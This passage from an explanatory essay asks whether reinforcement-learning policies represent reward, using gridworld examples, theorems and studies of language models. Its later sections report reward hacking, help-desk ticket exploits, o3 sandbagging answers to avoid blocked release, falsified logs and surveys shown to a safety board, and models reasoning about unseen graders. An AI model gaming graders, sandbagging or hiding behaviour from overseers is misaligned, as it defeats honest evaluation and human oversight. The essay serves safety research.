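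The objection is therefore right about the Amidar agent, whose behaviour depended on the score, but it doesn't apply to the Boat Race table, which never receives a score.

### Value estimators that share layers with the policy

Most modern policy-gradient methods train a value estimator, the *critic*, alongside the policy, the *actor*. The training algorithm subtracts the critic's estimate from the actual return and uses the difference as the multiplier, so actions become more likely when the return is higher than the estimate. In the two-action example, an estimate of 0.5 would have halved the first update, and the probability of A would have risen to 0.62 instead of 0.73. The critic's estimate is only used to calculate the multiplier, and the actor never receives it.

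However, the actor and critic often share layers, as in OpenAI's starter agent, and those layers then contain some information about value. The Boat Race networks that Huang and colleagues trained have this design. Their value output accounts for 65 of 15,749 weights, and deleting it would not change any moves. But the information in the shared layers would remain, and the actor might be using it.

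The actor need not represent the value that the critic estimates, because in this game the two need entirely different information. If the boat laps forever with a discount factor γ of 0.99, the value is about 50.8 at every corner and 49.2 on every arrow tile. The critic therefore only has to know which of the two kinds of tile the boat is on. That distinction doesn't help the actor, which has to know which way to go.

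Researchers have found the same mismatch elsewhere. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's errors dominate training, the shared layers may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the critic's ideal representation doesn't contain enough information to choose the best action. In that example, a policy limited to the critic's representation can do no better than take the same action every time.

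None of this shows that actors ignore value in practice. When the actor and critic share layers, researchers have to test whether the actor uses the value information in them. This question doesn't arise with plain REINFORCE because it has no critic.

### Which methods the proof covers

Some agents predict reward or value by design and could not act without doing so. Rainbow estimates the return of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. On an arrow tile in the Boat Race, going forward and going back have the same best return, so a tiny error in the estimates can decide whether Rainbow races or cheats. PlaNet needs its reward model to rank plans. Predicted reward directly determines what these agents do, even when the prediction is wrong.

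The agents estimate future reward, but they may not need those estimates to behave as they do. A table listing Rainbow's preferred move in each position of the Boat Race would earn just as much reward without containing any estimates.

| Training method | How reward or predicted reward is involved | Can the resulting policy lack any representation of reward? |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Multiplies the change to the weights | Yes |
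| Actor-critic, separate networks | Multiplies the change, after subtracting the critic's estimate | Yes |
| Actor-critic, shared layers | As above, and predicting value also shapes the shared layers | Possibly, but value is probably decodable, and its use needs testing |
| Value-based, such as Rainbow | The highest predicted return picks the action | No, if its predictions are any good |
| Planning with a reward model, such as PlaNet | Predicted reward ranks the plans | No, if its predictions are any good |

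"Yes" in this table means only that the training method doesn't force a policy to represent reward. A network trained with REINFORCE may still learn to predict reward from what it observes if that helps it act well. Ngo and colleagues point out that a single network with no separate reward model could learn to represent outcomes and plans in its weights and activations, but they treat how far existing networks do this as an open question.

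The Boat Race is also an easy case because the arrows always give the same reward. The best move from a given tile therefore never changes, and eight table entries cover every situation the boat can be in.

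## Finding the conditions under which high reward requires information about reward

A policy needs information about reward when the rewarded action changes while everything else it observes stays the same. The Boat Race never meets this condition, but a task with two buttons does.

### Two buttons

An episode lasts ten steps, and at each step the policy presses the left or the right button. Before each episode, a coin flip determines which button gives a reward of 1 per press; the other gives none. The buttons look the same in every episode.

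Suppose the policy can see the buttons, count the steps and remember its own presses, but can't see reward. Let q be the probability that it presses left at a given step. Nothing it observes depends on the coin flip, so q is the same whichever button pays. Its chance of earning a point at that step is therefore:

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

Over ten steps it averages 5. This holds for every such policy, however large the network and however long the training.

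If the policy can now see its last press and the reward for it, it can repeat a press that earned reward and switch buttons after one that didn't. The first press is a guess that earns 0.5 on average, and the other nine always earn 1, so the policy averages 9.5. No policy can do better, because nothing indicates which button to press first.

Small changes to the task alter how much the policy gains from seeing reward:

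| Version of the task | Best average without seeing reward | Best average when the last press and its reward are visible |
|---|---|---|
| Each button equally likely to pay | 5 | 9.5 |
| Left button pays in 80 percent of episodes | 8 | 9.8 |
| A lamp lights up above the paying button | 10 | 10 |
| A new coin flip before every press | 5 | 5 |

With the lamp, the observation changes along with the rewarded action, so the policy can ignore reward. If a new coin flip chooses the rewarded button before every press, past reward doesn't predict which button will be rewarded next. If the left button is usually the rewarded one, always pressing left earns 8 out of a possible 9.8, so whether high reward requires information about reward depends on the threshold for "high".

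In the original task, we can calculate how much information a given score requires. A policy with an average score of 9 gets 0.5 of that from the first press, so it must be right on about 94 percent of the others. Fano's inequality then implies that its internal state on those later presses must carry, on average, at least 0.69 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about which button gives reward.

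This requires the second grade of representation, *used*, and therefore also *decodable*. It also meets Harding's criterion about error, because the policy will switch to the wrong button if someone feeds it a false 0 after a press that earned 1. But the information is about which action earns reward, not how much reward is coming. A policy that follows the switching rule earns 1 on every press from the second on, so there is nothing left to predict about its next reward.

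The policy doesn't need a concept of a grader to do this task. The whole rule has four cases, one for each combination of last press and last reward, and it works equally well whether a program, a person or a loose wire produces the reward of 1.

The policy also doesn't need reward as a separate input. If a coin drops into a tray after each rewarded press, the policy can average 9.5 by watching the tray. As with the boat's targets and points, it would be indeterminate whether the policy represents the coin or the reward.

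### Agents that learn within an episode

Some researchers deliberately train agents on problems like this. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. At each step the network receives the state of the environment, its last action, the reward for that action and a flag that marks the end of an episode. After several episodes in one environment, the network moves to a new one and its internal state resets. Different environments call for different strategies, so the network has to infer which environment it is in from its past actions and rewards.

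In one test, the network chose among five arms of a slot machine, each of which gave a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability. Over 100 pulls, random choice earned 49.9 on average, and the expected total for any policy without information about reward was at most 50. The trained network earned 78.7, about the same as the 78.3 earned by the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned only 438.9, while the Gittins index earned 463.7. A network of the same design matched the Gittins index after learning to copy its choices, so the shortfall came from the RL training and not from a limit on what the network could represent.

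Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained similar networks. When they removed the reward input and left the other inputs unchanged, the networks performed at chance on all their slot-machine tasks.

One of their tasks had eleven arms and five pulls. A hidden target arm gave a reward of 5 and nine others gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the target. For example, a reward of 0.2 meant that the target was arm 2. The agent learned to pull the eleventh arm once, giving up some immediate reward to identify the target, and then pull the target four times. This earns 20.55 on average, while a policy that can't observe reward can average at most 7.

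These agents bear on Turner's argument that RL with policy gradients would not, in general, produce reward optimizers. Both groups used policy-gradient methods and ended up with networks that learn from reward while their weights stay fixed. If someone changes which button gives reward halfway through an episode, a policy with no information about reward carries on as before, but one that follows the switching rule changes buttons after a single failure, with no further training. So we can't infer from how a training algorithm uses reward that the resulting policy won't track it.

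The learned procedure can also look unlike the algorithm that produced it. Wang and colleagues used a neuroscience task in which each of two opening moves usually leads to one place and occasionally to another. If a move leads to a reward by the unlikely route, the agent should switch to the other move next time, because that move reaches the rewarded place more often. The algorithm that trained the network has no model of these routes, yet the network switched as though it had one. They caution that other explanations could fit the same choices.

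This reply to Turner shows that policy gradients can produce a policy that uses reward, but it doesn't show that the policy pursues reward in any broad sense. A policy with the switching rule follows its reward *input*, which designers normally copy from the number that training uses. If that input were 1 after every left press while the training log recorded 0, the policy would keep pressing left.

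### The good regulator theorem

Several theorems are often cited as proof that capable agents must contain models, but it does not follow that these agents must model reward. The oldest theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers a regulator that responds to events in a system. The event and the response together determine an outcome, and a regulator is optimal if it gives the outcomes the lowest possible entropy, making them as predictable as possible.

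If a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more predictable by shifting towards whichever one is already more common, so it isn't optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome. The simplest optimal regulator is then a fixed function from events to responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

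By that standard, the Boat Race table is a model of the track because it assigns one move to each position. A regulator that gives the same response to every event would also count as a model if that response happened to be optimal. The essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, which leaves it nothing to reconstruct. Conant and Ashby accept that other regulators may do equally well without being models, though these would be needlessly complicated. Their criterion also ignores reward. It measures only how predictable the outcomes are, so a heating system that always kept a house at freezing point would satisfy it perfectly.

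The essay repairs the theorem by adding memory. The regulator receives information about the system and stores some of it. It acts only after later information has determined which game it must play. If it plays optimally, stores as little as possible and may face a wide enough range of games, what it stores must be equivalent to the probabilities it should assign to the system's possible states. The two-button task is similar, where the hidden state is which button gives reward.

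Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calculated what a policy loses if its memory leaves out something it needs. The theorem concerns bets on future observations. Take pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets: the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other (γ here is a margin, not a discount factor). A policy whose memory never tells such histories apart loses, on average, at least this fraction of its best possible success rate:

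½ × 4γ / (1 + 2γ)

With γ at 0.25, a policy that can't tell the two kinds of episode apart loses at least a third of the reward it could have earned. We can check this with less reliable buttons, where the better one gives a reward of 1 on three presses out of four and the worse one on one out of four. A policy that can't tell the episodes apart earns 0.5 per press, and one that can earns 0.75.

Nayebi's theorem applies to reward only if reward, or something that reveals it, is among the observations the agent has to bet on. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions that its tasks never test.

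### Models of the environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must know to cope with changes in its environment. Their agent observes part of the environment, makes one decision and receives a utility, which plays the role of reward. It knows what has changed, and its decision doesn't affect the environment. They proved that if the agent decides optimally under a very broad class of changes, its decisions are almost always enough to infer the causal relations among all the variables that influence utility. If it decides only nearly optimally, its decisions are enough to infer an approximate version of those relations.

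In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor who sorts patients by risk moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment. To do well there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. Richens and Everitt assume that the utility function is known and exclude changes to it, so the theorem doesn't show that the doctor must have a model of utility.

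Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, left out reward functions. Their agent instead receives a goal as input, such as reaching one state and then another. They assume that for every goal with up to n stages, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

The agent's choices then reveal how its environment works. To find out how often a certain move succeeds, a researcher can give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: the move succeeds at most k times in a series of attempts, or it succeeds more than k times. The agent has to commit to one of these with its first action. When k is low it will choose "more than k", and when k is high it will choose "at most k". The point at which it changes over shows roughly how often it should expect the move to succeed. If P is the true probability,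 the error in the estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The estimate is within about 0.05 of the true probability for a move that works half the time, given goals of up to 201 stages and a shortfall of at most 10 percent. In a simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered these probabilities with a low average error, even though their agent failed completely at some goals. They also proved that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain any information about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the main theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe.

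The theorem requires the agent to have a model of the environment, but the agent is given its goal. It is like the policy with the lamp, because its instructions change whenever the desired behaviour does. It can follow them without information about how anyone scores the result. Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

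A model of the environment predicts what will happen after an action, and a model of reward predicts how the action will score. PlaNet has separate components for the two. An agent could have a perfect map of the Boat Race track without knowing which tiles give reward. An agent that follows the switching rule for the buttons uses reward and models almost nothing else. The two kinds of model overlap when the scoring takes place inside the environment that the agent has to predict. For example, if a coding agent's working folder contains the test file that will grade it, a complete model of the folder includes the grader.

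Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, studied policies that are optimal for a single fixed reward function. An observer who knows the reward but initially knows nothing about how the environment works gains n log m bits about the environment by learning the optimal policy, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. The result is the same for every reward function that isn't constant. With eight states and four actions it is 16 bits, exactly the amount needed to write down the policy as a table containing only moves. This observer can therefore treat the entire table as information about the environment, while one who knew the environment but not the reward could treat the same table as information about reward.

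### Reward functions that behaviour cannot tell apart

Very different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, in which designers add extra rewards to speed up training. They showed how to do this without changing which policies are best. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is again the discount factor. Over an unending run with γ below one, all but one of the added terms cancel:

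Σ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀)

The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

In the Boat Race, a boat doing laps gains 2 when it moves onto an arrow and loses 1 when it moves off. With γ at 0.99, let Φ be 0 on the corner tiles and −1.51 on the arrow tiles. Moving onto an arrow now earns 2 − 0.99 × 1.51, and moving off one earns −1 + 1.51. The boat therefore earns the same amount at every step, about 0.51, and its table of moves is still optimal.

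The same is true of the boat that steps back and forth over one arrow. Under the original rewards, the internal state that steers this boat correlates with the next reward. Under the shaped rewards, both moves earn the same reward, so the state would carry no information about the next reward, even though it would steer the boat just as before.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) pointed out that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable under several kinds of evidence, including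 demonstrations and comparisons between runs.

Inferring a reward function from a policy's behaviour therefore does not show that the policy contains one. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about older theorems that assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent based on its choices. It may be possible to assign both to a policy that acts purely at random, which has not had to learn anything.

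The two-button argument still holds. Adding 2 to every reward, so that one button gives 3 and the other gives 2, doesn't change which button is better, and the policy still has to tell 3 from 2 to find it. A high score can require a policy to track information about reward only if that information affects which action is best.

Observing behaviour in more environments narrows down the possible reward functions. According to Richens and colleagues, an observer must know the optimal policy in several environments to fully determine the reward. Suppose a boat performs optimally on hundreds of tracks, each with the arrows in different places. An observer could work out that following the arrows earns reward, but the boat itself might contain only a rule for following arrows, and that rule would earn the same reward. The boat would need information about reward only if following the arrows earned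 reward on some tracks and not on others, and nothing else it could see distinguished those tracks.

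## Judging how much the policy knows about its own scoring

A policy needs a source of information about reward before it can use any. The networks that play the Boat Race receive only a description of the board, so they can learn about reward only through the tiles that correlate with reward. A language model playing the same game also has what it learned in pretraining, and its prompt may state the scoring rule. From earlier RL, it may also have learned what human raters like, or that coding tasks often end with tests it can't see.

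So situational awareness about scoring comes in degrees, and each lets a policy do something different:

| What the policy has to go on | A case | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the score | A small network looping in the Boat Race | Repeat whatever training strengthened |
| A scoring rule in the prompt | A language model that reads that each arrow tile gives 3 points | Plan for points |
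| Knowledge of what raters like | A chatbot that agrees with people's stated views | Give the preferred answer even when it is false |
| A belief that some grader exists | A coding model that expects hidden tests | Attend to things the task never mentions |
| A detailed model of this grader | A model that guesses its answer will go to another language model, which will score how believable it is | Aim at the grader's weak points |
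| A way to tell graded settings from ungraded ones | Simulated organisms that dropped an unwanted behaviour during tests | Behave differently when nothing is scoring |

These degrees don't build on one another. Ngo and colleagues mention a 2001 experiment in which digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated. They stopped the unwanted behaviours during the evaluation and resumed them afterwards. Any cue that differed between the test and ordinary life would have been enough, and the organisms almost certainly had no notion of a grader. A language model, however, can have an elaborate theory of its grader that is completely wrong.

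### Language models in the Boat Race

GPT-5-mini's loop in the Boat Race looks the same on the board as a small network's, but we can read the model's prompt to see what information it had. Çağatan and Zhao told it that it was an agent in a gridworld, that the letter A marked its position and that it could move up, down, left or right. They also gave it the current board as text, along with its four most recent boards and moves, and asked it to reason before choosing. The prompt contained no goal, no scoring rule and no reward, not even for the previous move. They left these out partly because a model that had read about the games in training might recognise them and imitate safe behaviour.

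GPT-5-mini therefore had no more access to the score than the small network, and the arrow rewards had less to do with its loop. Those rewards had shaped the small network's weights, but GPT-5-mini played with fixed weights and saw no rewards, so nothing in the game could have taught it that looping earned reward. It may have guessed that arrow tiles were worth stepping on, or it may just have got stuck. In the episode that Çağatan and Zhao show in detail, it began stepping on and off a single arrow only after step 36 of 50. A few steps later it wrote that it had been going back and forth, but it continued.

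GPT-5-mini didn't score high either, averaging 9.43 out of a maximum of 25 for 50 steps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, completed laps and averaged 24.07. Çağatan and Zhao count GPT-5-mini's behaviour as reward hacking, but given these scores it looks more like a failure to play well.

Other language models did learn to loop from the reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on the game itself. The method runs several episodes from the same start and makes the moves in the better-scoring ones more likely. Before training, the four models averaged between −24 and −36 points. All four learned to step on and off one arrow tile, and the two largest reached about 22 points while making almost no progress round the track. These models could discuss the board in English, but their prompts still contained no reward. They learned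 the loop much as the small networks did, through updates that depended on the reward.

Çağatan and Zhao say the models never tried a lap because they could read the board well enough to pursue the nearest reward. This assumes that the models were looking for reward, which the experiment doesn't show. A lap and a loop also earn the same reward, so once the models were looping, training didn't push them to switch to laps.

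Even when neither can see the score, a language model has an advantage over a small network because it can guess what the game is for. A network that starts from random weights has no prior knowledge to help it recognize a ring of arrows as a racetrack. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without any instructions about them. A related model without the extended reasoning, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, averaged −19.94 under the same prompt. When Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps, its average rose to 6.82, still far below that of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had worked out the task from the layout.

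The prompt in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* gives the scoring rule and an instruction to maximise reward over 20 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both drove laps by default and earned 10 points, the maximum. Their laps don't show whether they were following the points or the look of the track, because both lead to the same moves.

In one condition, each model read its moves and visible rewards after every three episodes and rewrote its strategy. In the run that the paper traces round by round, Claude's visible reward fell from 10 to 0 and then to −5. A policy that loses reward isn't exploiting it, although the paper describes this as reward hacking. Claude may simply have been confused, because the study's standard gridworld instruction is to find a route to "the goal G", and the Boat Race board has no G.

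The same study includes a help-desk version of the problem in which the exploit does raise the visible score. An agent handles ten support tickets. Resolving a ticket earns 1 visible point, while closing it without resolving it earns 3 but counts against the agent on a hidden measure. Without any reflection, both models closed all ten tickets this way in every final-round run, for 30 points instead of 10. A model that collects points because its prompt asks for them is using information about reward, but it may only be following instructions, which doesn't require a model of the grader.

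### Situationally-aware reward hacking

Ngo and colleagues use the term *situationally-aware reward hacking* for reward hacking by a policy that can reason about flaws in its feedback. Such a policy could behave as intended most of the time and exploit a flaw only where it predicts that nobody will detect it. Because its behaviour would depend on whether anyone was watching, it would need a model of its grader that affects what it does. The boat could not have done this. Its developers only had to watch it circling, on fire, to see the exploit, and nothing suggests that being watched made any difference to its behaviour.

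Some of Ngo and colleagues' examples need less awareness than others. A model that agrees with a supervisor's stated views may only be following a habit. In another example, the correct answer to every earlier question in the prompt was "A". Models picked up the pattern, answered "A" even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Ngo and colleagues call this only a potential example, and a model can follow a pattern without being able to report that it did.

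Two other cases that Ngo and colleagues describe would be hard to explain as habit. A policy might work out which lies its developers' interpretability tools could catch, and tell only lies they would miss. Or it might recognise whether it was training in the real world, in a simulation or on stored data, and use that to judge which misbehaviour would be penalised. When Ngo and colleagues first set out the argument in 2022, both cases were predictions about future systems.

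Penalties are harder to interpret with a policy like this. If a developer penalises the misbehaviour that supervisors catch, the policy may learn to behave better or learn which misbehaviour they miss, and observed cheating falls in both cases. The developer can't avoid the problem by keeping the model ignorant, because much of that knowledge is useful for honest work. A model that knows what it knows can give better-calibrated answers, and one that understands its own abilities can choose an approach that is likely to succeed.

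### Testing awareness with questions

The most direct way to measure situational awareness is to ask the model about itself. Early question sets covered a model's architecture and training, and their first results were inconclusive. By 2023, Ngo and colleagues had found that a version of GPT-4 answered 85 percent of one such set correctly, so these questions probably no longer distinguish leading models from one another. The *Situational Awareness Dataset* of 2024 is broader, and researchers still cite it as evidence of what models know about themselves.

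A correct answer may not show awareness, though. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, notes that scores on the dataset correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. The dataset may therefore measure general ability as much as a model's awareness of its own situation. The review raises a similar doubt about studies in which models recognise evaluations or describe their own behaviour. A model may recognise a public benchmark because it memorised it, and it may describe itself in phrases it learned in training.

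The review calls the evidence conflicted and judges situational awareness "weakly implausible" overall, giving weight to a 2025 study in which models failed situational awareness tasks in a constrained environment. The studies it covers date from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, though the doubt about memorisation applies whatever their date.

Even a good question set would miss much of what matters for reward. A model could know who made it and roughly how many weights it has without knowing what its grader checks. It could also answer every question about graders correctly but never think of them while fixing a bug. To find out whether it thinks of them, researchers have to look at what it considers when nobody has asked about graders.

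### Metagaming during o3's training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, did this with the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. In tabletop games, a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say a model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the story its task presents. This counts as metagaming even if the model hasn't decided whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and even if its guesses about the grader are wrong.

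Researchers tested versions of o3 from different points in part of its capabilities training, the RL meant to make it better at difficult tasks, before any safety training. They used alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. At the start, the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2 percent of samples. By the end, it did so in 20.6 percent, though the training contained no alignment tests. On tests of engineering ability, such mentions stayed at zero throughout, but metagaming in the wider sense rose on both kinds of test. More recent training runs have shown a similar rise in metagaming.

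Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In one test, Log Falsification, metagaming rose steadily while the model wrote about the same amount.

The model's apparent awareness of its scoring varies across the transcripts. In an impossible coding task, it wondered about "hidden tests" that might run after it submitted its work. In another test, the instructions told it not to use code for its calculations. It considered whether anyone would see code it ran during its private reasoning, decided that someone would, and followed the rule. In Log Falsification, it went further and guessed that another language model might judge whether its answer was believable, or that a program might look for certain keywords. It called the thing scoring it both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", so it is hard to tell whether it thought it was being evaluated or trained.

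In some tests the model also searched its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there. Agents showed a similar interest on a larger scale in a later security incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that these agents had mainly been trying to learn how they were scored.

A keyword search would have missed much of this. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" as training went on, to refer to whatever was judging it from outside the task. It used "Redwood", the name of the safety research group, for almost anything to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many transcripts by hand to spot these terms.

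They then compared the model at the end of this stretch with the o3 that OpenAI released, which had also gone through safety training:

| Test | What the model is asked to do | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | Fix a software problem that has no solution | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Sandbagging QA | Answer questions after learning that a high score will block its release | 23.5% | 54.5% |
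| Log Falsification | Record readings that break a limit, with a strong push towards hiding them | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In Sandbagging QA, the share of samples with misaligned actions (deliberately poor answers) rose along with metagaming, from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. In Log Falsification, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent, but the reason for the improvement isn't clear. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that the model may have learned to be honest for the right reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Its written reasoning can't show which, so researchers have had to look for unstated awareness of graders in the network's activations.

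### Whether metagaming is anything more than careful reading

Critics object that the term "metagaming" makes ordinary inference sound suspicious. A language model receives only text, and pretraining teaches it to infer where text comes from and what its writer intended. A prompt that looks like an exam question probably is one, and a good reader will notice. The definition also depends on what the writer expects the model to think about, which the text doesn't state. Suppose two engineers write the same coding task. One expects the model to think about how its work will be tested, as part of doing the job properly, while the other thinks the model shouldn't consider grading at all. The same reasoning would be diligence by the first engineer's standard and metagaming by the second's, and the model can't tell which of them wrote the prompt without thinking about the writer.

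The problem appears in one of the study's own examples. The Situational Awareness Dataset includes questions that show a piece of text and ask whether it is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The o3 version got one of these wrong after reasoning at length about where the question might have come from, although that reasoning was relevant because the question was itself about where text comes from. The phrase is also vague enough that a careful person might want to know who wrote it before answering.

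In reply, one author has agreed that the concept is loose and could be improved, and has said that this transcript was there to show how tangled the model's reasoning can get. The reply relies on clearer cases, such as when a model's task mentions no monitor but the model follows an instruction because a monitor might otherwise catch it. The model has then brought in something that the task did not. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also exclude cases in which the scenario supplies all the information about oversight. They write that metagaming does no harm in itself and is probably useful for many tasks.

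The objection is a good reason not to read a high rate of metagaming as a sign of bad intentions, or to put much weight on small differences in the rate. It matters less for whether a policy represents its grader. That depends on whether the model distinguishes what the prompt's writer wants from what the grader will check, and acts on the difference, even if the writer never thought of grading as part of the task. Inferring the writer's wishes is ordinary reading, but a model that takes a shortcut because it notices that the tests can't detect it is also responding to how it will be graded.

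### Why the line blurs in language models

Several separate things make it harder to say whether a language model represents reward than whether the boat does.

A language model learns the concept of reward in pretraining, so a signal for reward inside its network might just reflect its understanding of the word. In the boat's network, such a signal could only have come from playing the game. What a model has read can also affect how it acts. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which language models changed their outputs to match descriptions of AI systems in their training documents, even though the descriptions contained no sample outputs and were only indirectly connected to the prompt. A model that has read about AI systems gaming their graders could therefore pick up some of that behaviour without being rewarded for it.

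Another difficulty is that in most training, the grader rewards exactly what the user wants. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 coding tasks, and in 9,950 of them the tests accept exactly what the user asked for. A policy that tries to satisfy the user and one that tries to satisfy the grader can differ only on the other 50. If the reward for each task is between 0 and 1, their average rewards differ by at most 0.005. The model might also have a single internal state for "what is wanted here" that covers both, like the boat's state for targets and points.

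Schoen and Nitishinskaya see the same problem in safety training. A model could pass by working out what the feedback rewards, without considering what would benefit the user or what OpenAI's published rules for its models require. If its guess about the reward was wrong, it might adjust the guess more easily than stop guessing. They suggest this as a reason metagaming hardly fell in the Impossible Coding Task.

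Knowing about a grader is also different from using that knowledge. OpenAI asked o3 to judge, after the fact, whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Its ability to tell them apart did not significantly improve over the period in which its mentions of alignment tests rose tenfold. The model may have had this knowledge all along and started to mention it more often.

Reasoning about how it is scored doesn't necessarily change what a model does, either. In one test, the model fills in a private survey about what powers it would like in future, then must give a copy to a safety board that will refuse upgrades to a model that seems to want too much power. As training went on, the model reasoned more about oversight and considered a wider range of things that might earn reward. The rate at which it falsified the copy rose and fell but ended close to where it began, and successful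 reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments. Only an experiment on the model's beliefs about its grader can show whether the reasoning affects the choice.

A model may use what it knows in one setting but not in another. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran two versions of Sandbagging QA, both of which told the model that it was in an evaluation. In the usual version, a score above a threshold would block the model's release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. In the other, a score below the threshold would block its release. Signs of evaluation awareness increased over training only in the version with a reason to do badly. The model had the same knowledge and nearly the same prompt in both, so a researcher who had tried only one version would have misjudged the model's general tendency.

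Metagaming seems to be rare in everyday use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it by hand in about 0.01 percent of a sample of conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company, and in about 0.03 percent of the model's turns in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic. The two figures can't be compared because they come from different models and count different things. Both leave out cases that the automatic filter didn't flag or that the model didn't put into words. In the confirmed cases, the models were thinking about oversight while talking with real users, but showed no sign that they could tell real use from a test.

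## Estimating whether training favours policies that represent reward

The Boat Race table proves that a policy can earn the maximum reward without representing reward. But nobody trained the table, so it is little help in working out what kind of policy RL has produced in a language model. Policies that model their graders can score just as well. A large network could implement either kind, and researchers disagree about which kind training tends to produce.

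### What reward strengthens

Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* starts with someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain makes the thoughts and decisions that led to that bite more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts may have been that the pizza shop was nearby or that it would be fun to see friends, and none of them had to be about reward. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy gradients in general. The revised claim is that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

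So a thought about reward must occur and affect what the agent does before reward can strengthen it. Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. While the AI is dealing with trash, the updates strengthen whatever recognises and grabs trash. Suppose the AI later learns what the button does. Pressing it would make the AI press it more often in future, but its training has given it no reason to want that. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, because it would clear less trash if it came to care about the button.

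Many people argue that training keeps the policies with the highest reward, so it must produce policies that pursue reward. Turner replies that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Turner's counterexample to the general argument is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that try to maximise it.

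The comparison with evolution shows that the inference can fail, but not that it usually does. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models would fake good behaviour to gain power, Carlsmith (2023) points out that humans had no concept of genetic fitness for most of evolutionary history, so they couldn't have adopted it as a goal. A language model that has read about RL does have the concept of reward. The point about red objects is sound, but it applies only if reward and the red object always occur together.

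### The exceptions Turner allowed

If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the brain strengthens that thought too. Turner describes this as one way to become a reward optimizer, an agent that would choose reward over completing the task. Some people seem to value reward for its own sake, and Turner expected capable RL agents to value it too, though less than other things.

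Some algorithms would guarantee a reward optimizer under ideal conditions. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table of how valuable each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world gives an enormous reward, that value eventually reaches the agent's current position, and the agent sets off to find the drug. But the guarantee depends on the algorithm covering every state, and Turner notes that a real AI that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself.

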